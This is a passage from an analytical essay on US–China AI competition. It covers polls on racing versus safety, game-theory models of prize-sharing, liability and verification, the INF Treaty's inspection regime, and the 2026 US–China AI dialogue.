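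Opinion in Congress is also hard to establish. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support from both parties for keeping the American lead at a hearing in June 2026. The legislators at one hearing are not a representative sample of Congress, and those who want the US to lead can also want limits on AI. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, November 2026) describes two possible alliances, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans to constrain the pace of AI, and one of pragmatists from both parties to strengthen American leadership. This is a commentator's description, and it doesn't count how many members belong to each faction.

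Much of the evidence on elite opinion is of this kind, and CSET's more systematic count is of articles, not people. A survey could do better. Plous's Cold War work suggests asking legislators and officials in both countries to rank four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only we race, and only they race. Those who put "only we race" first are in something like a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, while those who put "both hold back" first may be in a stag hunt. Asking officials only whether their country should lead in AI would reveal very little, because players in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt could both say yes. The survey would have to be anonymous to get candid answers. Asking each side to predict the other's answers would also show how far the two governments misjudge each other.

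## What the public thinks about racing and cooperating

Most Americans think it is important for their country to lead in AI. But when one pollster made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead as a result. These findings come from different questions and conflict less than they first seem to.

### Wanting the lead and wanting stricter rules

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% answered 6 or higher and 37% answered 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND paid for the work with its own income and donations.

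Between 3 and 7 April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. The firm's public summary names no outside sponsor and gives neither the exact question nor the percentages, so the majority could be large or very small.

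People can want the United States to stay ahead in AI without putting that goal above all others. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters separate questions about competition with China and domestic regulation. A majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

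*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. RAND concluded that the public thinks winning the AI race should be a top national priority, but its respondents rated one goal without comparing it with any other, so their answers can't support that conclusion.

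The choice of scale matters too. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults almost the same question as RAND, but gave the answer choices in words. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Adding the "somewhat" group gives 77%, close to RAND's 72%. But Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that only 22% chose the strongest answer, compared with 37% in RAND's survey. RAND labelled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have encouraged people to choose it. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the surveys.

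People can want the United States to lead in AI without seeing the competition as zero-sum. In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND suggests that many of them care more about the technology's opportunities than about beating China.

### Costs, China and the middle option

Some poll questions mention a drawback without offering an alternative. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. People who already think AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as much of a drawback.

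In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. The question did not mention China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose the public interest, including 77% of Republicans.

Politico's *Poll* (2026), published the same month, did name China and included a drawback in each answer. Respondents could put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster, or put beating China first even if that meant fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement, 42% chose each answer. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Both groups' shares for safety are well below the 77% of Republicans who chose the public interest in the Fox poll.

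The mention of China probably explains part of this difference, but "the public interest" is also a more attractive phrase than "well-regulated", and Trump voters are not quite the same group as Republicans. A clean test would randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same question, naming China in only one version.

Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, surveyed 1,040 people. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, said people found both stopping AI and giving industry free rein unacceptable, and wanted "some third way".

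The question described that third way, the careful approach, as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would oppose that goal, and people who wanted to stop AI altogether would also have chosen the careful approach over racing. The 75% therefore includes both people who wanted development with safeguards and people who would have preferred no development.

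Two polls from September 2026 suggest that some people who would support a pause in AI development prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% of the more than 2,000 adults in a Politico poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause development outright. Quinnipiac offered four answers about the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

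A sponsor with a stake in the results can influence them through choices like these without inventing any answers. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' jobs are threatened by AI, paid for a survey that found safeguards and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). But Fox, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC also found large majorities for safety, so the evidence of public support for safety doesn't depend on campaigners' polls.

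### What people think they would be giving up

Change Research worded its question as if the United States were ahead in AI. In Pew's survey two months later, only 12% of Americans thought their country was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level, and 33% were unsure. People who believe China is already ahead give up little by accepting rules that might "cede" the lead, so support for the rules might fall if more people thought the United States was ahead.

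The choice between strict rules and the lead also leaves out the option of both countries holding back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that expects its rival to race does better to race too, however much harm a shared catastrophe would do. By that reasoning, a majority willing to hold back while China went ahead would seem to be making a mistake. But people can support strict rules without being willing to let China build AGI first, because rules can also prevent fraud, leaks of personal data and other harms at home, which benefits Americans whatever China does.

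Politico's September poll also included a question closer to the dilemma in the models. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). People can take the shared danger seriously and still doubt that their own country's restraint would reduce it.

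That same month, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 61% of them thought people would keep little or no control over such a system. These voters might support a ban that bound every country, but their opposition to superintelligence in general does not show what they would want if China were about to build it.

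### Experiments on the public's priorities

In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

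Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but being on the political left or right made no difference.

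The preference for safety was especially strong in the United States, but Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The proposals included no information about what other countries would do, so the experiment shows that people value safety more than innovation when they have to choose, but not how much of an advantage they would give up to a rival.

In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that a single positive message about AI's effects on the environment made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The messages were not about China, but the result suggests that opinions on AI policy are easy to move, at least briefly.

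An older experiment tested messages about the race itself. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published it in January 2019, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. The other participants each read one of three short news articles:

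- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

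Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement about military investment and the one about cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. Each statement mentioned a downside, but participants didn't have to choose between them, and many apparently saw no conflict.

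Only the article on the risks of an arms race had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe found that its readers were also more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, and concluded that messages about the danger have to explain the trade-off. This may be why the Hawking article had less effect, since a person can agree that AI should benefit everyone without concluding that their own country should spend less on weapons. The nationalist article may have added little because every participant had already read about China and an arms race.

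These explanations are uncertain. The two warnings quoted different people, and readers may have reacted to Musk and Hawking rather than to what they said. Three articles and two statements also make six comparisons with the control group. Even if no article had any effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual test of significance. Unlike experiments with renamed laboratory games, this one can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects opinion, because every group read it.

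### Republicans, Democrats and agreements with China

By September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties varies greatly by subject. In the table, the figures for a pause are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
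|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% | 44% |
| US leadership is extremely or very important | Pew, June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
| The public interest comes before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% |

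Republicans and Democrats have similar views on putting the public interest first but differ much more on leadership and international coordination. Republicans who want safeguards may therefore support American rules but reject an international agreement. Among all voters, 51% favoured international coordination and 49% preferred that the United States act independently.

The phrase "other countries" could mean Britain as easily as China. Questions about general relations with China are about the rival, but they don't mention AI. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, though Republicans were still more concerned with limiting its rise. But a person could favour friendly relations and still not trust the Chinese government to honour an AI treaty.

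Americans are not very hopeful that the United States and China will cooperate on AI. Zhang and Dafoe's participants put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI share human values at 48% on average, and on preventing invasive surveillance at 40%. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the two countries. These answers are predictions, and people who think an agreement is unlikely may still want one.

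A more useful poll would ask whether people would support a slowdown if inspectors could confirm that China was slowing down too, and what they would want if China refused. The Fox and Chicago Council surveys predate Trump and Xi's November 2026 talks, which may have made Republicans more open to such an agreement.

### Public opinion in China

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included 2,036 people in China. Along with people in Britain and the United States, they were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. The Chinese respondents preferred governments to companies as regulators, and were the only group to prefer national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

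The Chinese participants leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such surveys. The result is weak evidence that they prefer safety, and it does not show that they don't care about it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to the economic growth that AI could bring.

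They also suggest that people in China and the United States are unenthusiastic about international rules because their countries lead in AI. This would fit a concern with relative gains, since shared rules might reduce a leader's advantage. But people in China may simply trust their own government more than an international body.

A spring 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center found that 90% of Chinese people wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs. The Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* puts the figure for Americans at 60%. An active role could mean leading a safety agreement or trying to dominate other countries, so we can infer little from this result about support for an AI race.

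People polled in China may hesitate to criticise official policy to a stranger or on a website, and researchers there may avoid sensitive questions. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited their sample through a commercial survey company and matched it to the population by age, gender and education, but participants may still have differed from other Chinese people in their access to the internet or interest in technology. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine places, including China, about military AI, cautions that its data do not represent global opinion.

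Participants may have overstated their support for government control of AI because they feared contradicting the government. That fear less obviously explains their preference for national rules, since official publications such as Qiushi call for global governance of AI. Still, they may have thought national control was the more patriotic answer.

### Are these views settled?

Polls from 2024 to 2026 found concern about AI safety among Americans in both parties, with questions worded in many ways. Some measures also changed little over shorter periods. For example, Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

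Opinions on China and on party leadership look less settled. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that between 2024 and 2025, support for engagement with China rose from 38% to 59% among the youngest adults and from 38% to 48% among baby boomers. Views that change this much in a year could change back after a military crisis or a major cyberattack.

Neither party has firmly won the public's trust on AI. After an NBC News poll in March 2026, one of its pollsters, the Republican Bill McInturff, called the issue "up for grabs" (The Greek Courier, 2026). In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage (Rothschild, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll later that month, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

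The public is hard to sort into supporters and opponents of a race, as young people's answers show. In the NBC poll, voters aged 18 to 34 were among those with the most negative views of AI. In Pew's survey, only 26% of adults under 30 called American leadership very or extremely important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in the Fox poll, voters under 30 were less likely than older voters to call regulation urgent or to put the public interest ahead of innovation. A young person may dislike AI and care little about beating China, but also distrust whoever would write the rules.

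### Opinion and policy

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the end of October 2026, despite the public's preference for safeguards. Trump continued to oppose a slowdown because of China, even though 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. His position is less risky than it might seem, since many of those people would not have voted for him anyway and the MAGA voters in Politico's May poll were evenly divided. But only 13% of all Trump voters in that poll wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

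Some legislators have resisted deregulation. In 2025 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat her colleague Ted Cruz's proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. The result matched public support for safeguards, but Blackburn said she wanted to protect children and Tennessee's creative workers, so it is hard to say how much national opinion mattered. In Utah, a Republican legislator introduced an AI safety bill that the White House opposed.

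Politicians can also choose the poll that supports what they already wanted. According to ArcaMax, Cruz was describing AI as a race with China by 2016, nine years before RAND's survey. The American government introduced controls on chip exports in 2022 for security reasons. Public support for slowing China's AI development fits those controls, but voters may have come to support them partly because leaders of both parties did.

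Roussel and colleagues think that growing concern makes a pause more likely, but acknowledge that it can change public debate without changing policy. One obstacle may be that the people closest to power have different priorities. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Another is that people can want safer AI without basing their vote on it. In September 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026), but they may still choose a candidate because of the economy.

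## Correcting beliefs, sharing gains and verifying restraint

The right remedy for a race depends on what causes it. If American officials wrongly believe that whatever benefits China harms the United States, information about the payoffs might change their minds. If they understand the payoffs but wrongly believe that China will race no matter what, they need evidence of what China is doing. In a real prisoner's dilemma, both countries race even though their beliefs are accurate, so the remedy has to change the payoffs.

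### Correcting mistaken beliefs

The best-tested ways of reducing zero-sum beliefs come from research on negotiation. In Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie's 1990 study, about 68% of negotiators began by assuming that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. In 1991 Thompson reported that telling negotiators to ask about the other side's priorities, or to reveal their own, made their beliefs more accurate and raised the pair's total profit, even when only one of the two followed the instruction.

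Feedback can also help. In a 1994 experiment, people who saw the other side's full payoffs after one negotiation did better in later ones than people who were told less. Deliberation seems to help too. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2000 that negotiators were more likely to abandon the fixed-pie assumption if they expected to have to explain their decisions. Giving people a reason for each purchase had a similar effect in Johnson and colleagues' experiments. These effects appeared within laboratory sessions, so the experiments don't show how long they last.

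We have better evidence on how long corrections last when the beliefs are about other people. In 2022 Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported that American Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for political violence by between 245% and 442%. Telling people the true figures lowered their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44% in another. The correction still had a significant effect on support about a month later. The mistake resembles the one that Yang and colleagues found, in which people overestimate how zero-sum others are, although support for violence is not itself a zero-sum belief.

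Mernyk and colleagues could correct the mistake because they had survey data that participants had little reason to doubt. Nobody has comparable data on what Chinese and American officials want. The officials could tell each other what they want, but a government that plans to race has a reason to say it would rather not race.

Exchanging information about priorities may be more useful. Suppose the United States cares most about early warning of dangerous AI incidents, and China cares most about access to chips. They could trade one for the other, like the recruit and employer who traded salary for a starting date. But more chips would also make it easier for China to race.

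### Sharing the prize

Even when both countries' beliefs are accurate, a treaty could ease the pressure to race by reducing what a country loses if it comes second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share. In David Tan's model, a shared disaster harms a country equally whether it or its rival deploys AGI first, so the prospect of disaster doesn't affect which of the two it prefers, but the division of the prize does.

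In the earlier example, AGI costs 10 to deploy, has a 70% chance of being safe, and causes each country a loss of 100 if it is unsafe. The two countries together can expect to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth at least 100. The table shows how much AGI must be worth before a country would rather lead than follow.

| Follower's share of the prize | Value at which leading beats following |
|---|---|
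| 0% | 14.3 |
| 10% | 17.9 |
| 30% | 35.7 |
| 43% | 100 |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

With a share of about 43%, neither country has a reason to deploy AGI before doing so benefits the two countries combined. A worse disaster requires a more equal split. If each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the share must be 49%. With an equal split, neither country would want to pay the cost of going first, so each might wait for the other even after AGI had become safe and valuable. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction.

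The idea that countries could promise to share the gains from AGI comes from the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, and a court could hold them to it. But if AGI gave one country power over all the others, nobody could make it share, so its promise would be least credible in the case where other countries most needed it.

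Countries could share the gains from AI as they develop it, for example by giving each other access to their models, but this might also help a rival in the race. Sharing the money would also do little for people whose main fear is living under the rival's political system.

### Making a reckless developer pay

Liability instead makes it more expensive to deploy first. If each country would lose D in a disaster, their combined loss would be 2D. That loss doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following, so a fine on the leader has to replace all of it. Tan therefore calculates that the fine should be 2D if the follower gets none of the prize. In the example that is 200, which the leader would pay only if its AGI turned out to be unsafe. If the follower got 20% of the prize, a fine of about 107 would be enough, so each measure reduces how much of the other is needed.

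Nobody would be left to collect the fine after an extinction, and the developer might be bankrupt after a lesser catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money with an independent custodian before they deploy. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong.

A fine of 200 with a 30% chance of applying has an expected cost of 60, so a certain loss of 60 would discourage an uncertified deployment just as much. However, a certified developer would lose nothing, so the scheme would depend on the certifier's judgment.

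Tan accepts that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents. A smaller deposit would still make developers somewhat more cautious. Governments could require deposits from companies, but no authority could require deposits from the United States and China. A country that used AGI to dominate the world could also take its deposit back.

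### Verification without trust

Countries do not have to trust each other to keep an agreement if each can see what the other is doing and respond in time. To see how much difference this makes in Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a country that starts to race, early enough for its rival to race as well. Let the shared catastrophic cost, c, be 25. If the inspectors miss the violation, the country that held back gets 19 and the one that raced gets 51. If they catch it, both race and each gets 35.

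The table shows how sure a country has to be that its rival will hold back before it does better to hold back itself.

| Chance that inspectors catch a racer in time | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 64% |
| 25% | No level is enough | 48% |
| 50% | 80% | 32% |
| 75% | 40% | 16% |
| 90% | 16% | 6% |

Inspectors who catch only half of all breaches still halve the confidence a country needs to hold back. When c is 10, the game without inspectors is a prisoner's dilemma, but once the chance of detection is above 37.5%, a country is no longer better off cheating if its rival holds back. Verification can therefore change countries' payoffs as well as their beliefs. But if there were no shared danger, even perfect inspection would give neither country a reason to hold back.

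These figures depend on the inspectors reporting in time. Discovering a secret project only after it had built AGI would be of little use. Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so a country that sees it is about to lose has less reason to deploy an unsafe system. Liability also depends on verification, since someone has to establish whether a developer deployed without a certificate.

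### How inspectors verified the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union had long rejected foreign inspections on its territory as a form of spying, but it accepted them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. If the Soviet government had cared only about relative numbers, it would have had good reason to refuse the treaty.

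Inspectors checked each country's declared stocks, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore X-rayed parts of the large shipments leaving the factory, which let them tell the two missiles apart without learning the full design of the SS-25.

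The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The timing suggests that the inspections helped keep the treaty working but does not prove it, because the inspections covered declared sites and might have missed a secret programme.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

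The closest equivalent to a missile factory is a large data centre. Satellites can photograph it, it uses as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make its most advanced chips. But the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish one permitted missile from a banned one. An agreement on pacing would allow most AI development and restrict only some of it, so inspectors would face a similar problem at every large data centre.

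Models are also much easier to hide than missiles. Inspectors can watch a crew crush a missile, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model. And a limit on computing power becomes less restrictive each year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

The most important difference between the INF Treaty and an AI agreement may be how much a country could gain by cheating. After the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have let either defeat the other. A hidden AGI project might let one country defeat its rival, so an AI agreement would need faster and more reliable detection than the INF Treaty did.

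Ownership is another complication, because governments owned the missiles but private companies build most advanced AI. Private ownership could also make inspection easier. Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to admitting independent evaluators, so inspections could begin without a government opening its own military laboratories.

### US–China talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The talks then lapsed for about two years. They resumed during a series of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, as Ng (2026) recounts in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

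eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns in the days before the Washington meeting. The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, which reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

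The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called the technology AI, not "super intelligence". More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would have to give.

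On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue. The two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

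The main AI result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne, he said competition would not affect that understanding and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

This agenda could correct some mistaken beliefs. An incident channel would let a government explain that a malfunction was not an attack. Each side could learn how seriously the other takes the danger by comparing tests, and a developer might become less sure that it is much safer than its rival. But nothing on the agenda would let either country check whether the other was restraining its AI development.

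### Safety and containment

Some Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, as the Global Times's reaction to Dario Amodei's September essay showed. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts expected these controls to strain the improved relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

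Inspections could add to the suspicion. Inspectors counting the chips in Chinese data centres could also learn which chips were smuggled, and the United States could use that information to enforce its export controls. China would have good reason to refuse inspections unless the agreement restricted what inspectors could record and how the United States could use it. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk solved a similar problem by showing inspectors only part of each missile.

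The Trump administration has a different objection. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This rules out a world AI authority, but not necessarily inspections between two countries. Under the INF Treaty, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other without an international inspectorate. Xi has been more welcoming in public. According to China's account of the Washington meeting, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Preventing misuse is easier to agree on than slowing down, because neither country has to give up any capability.

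### Would either country slow down?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' example, this is true if c is above 16 and each country is confident enough in the other's restraint. If c is between 0 and 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is rational only if inspectors are likely to catch a breach.

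Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. This is a strong objection to an exchange of promises, but a weaker one to an agreement with inspections, under which a country that starts racing can expect its rival to notice and start racing too.

Other sceptics predict that neither government will slow down. The talks so far support this prediction, since Bessent's agenda left out any slowdown and he still stresses the American lead. The prediction is compatible with Martin and Kelly's argument, because a slowdown could be in both countries' interests and still not happen if officials underestimate the danger, care too much about being first, or think that inspections would fail. Nothing the two governments have announced suggests that either has offered the other a verified slowdown, so it is not known how either would respond.

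A small trial would provide better evidence. The year before the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory at short notice, and American inspectors made their first such visit in 1987. The United States and China could each let the other's inspectors check how the chips in a single data centre were being used. This would show whether inspectors could make such checks without learning secrets unrelated to safety, and it would not slow either country's AI development.
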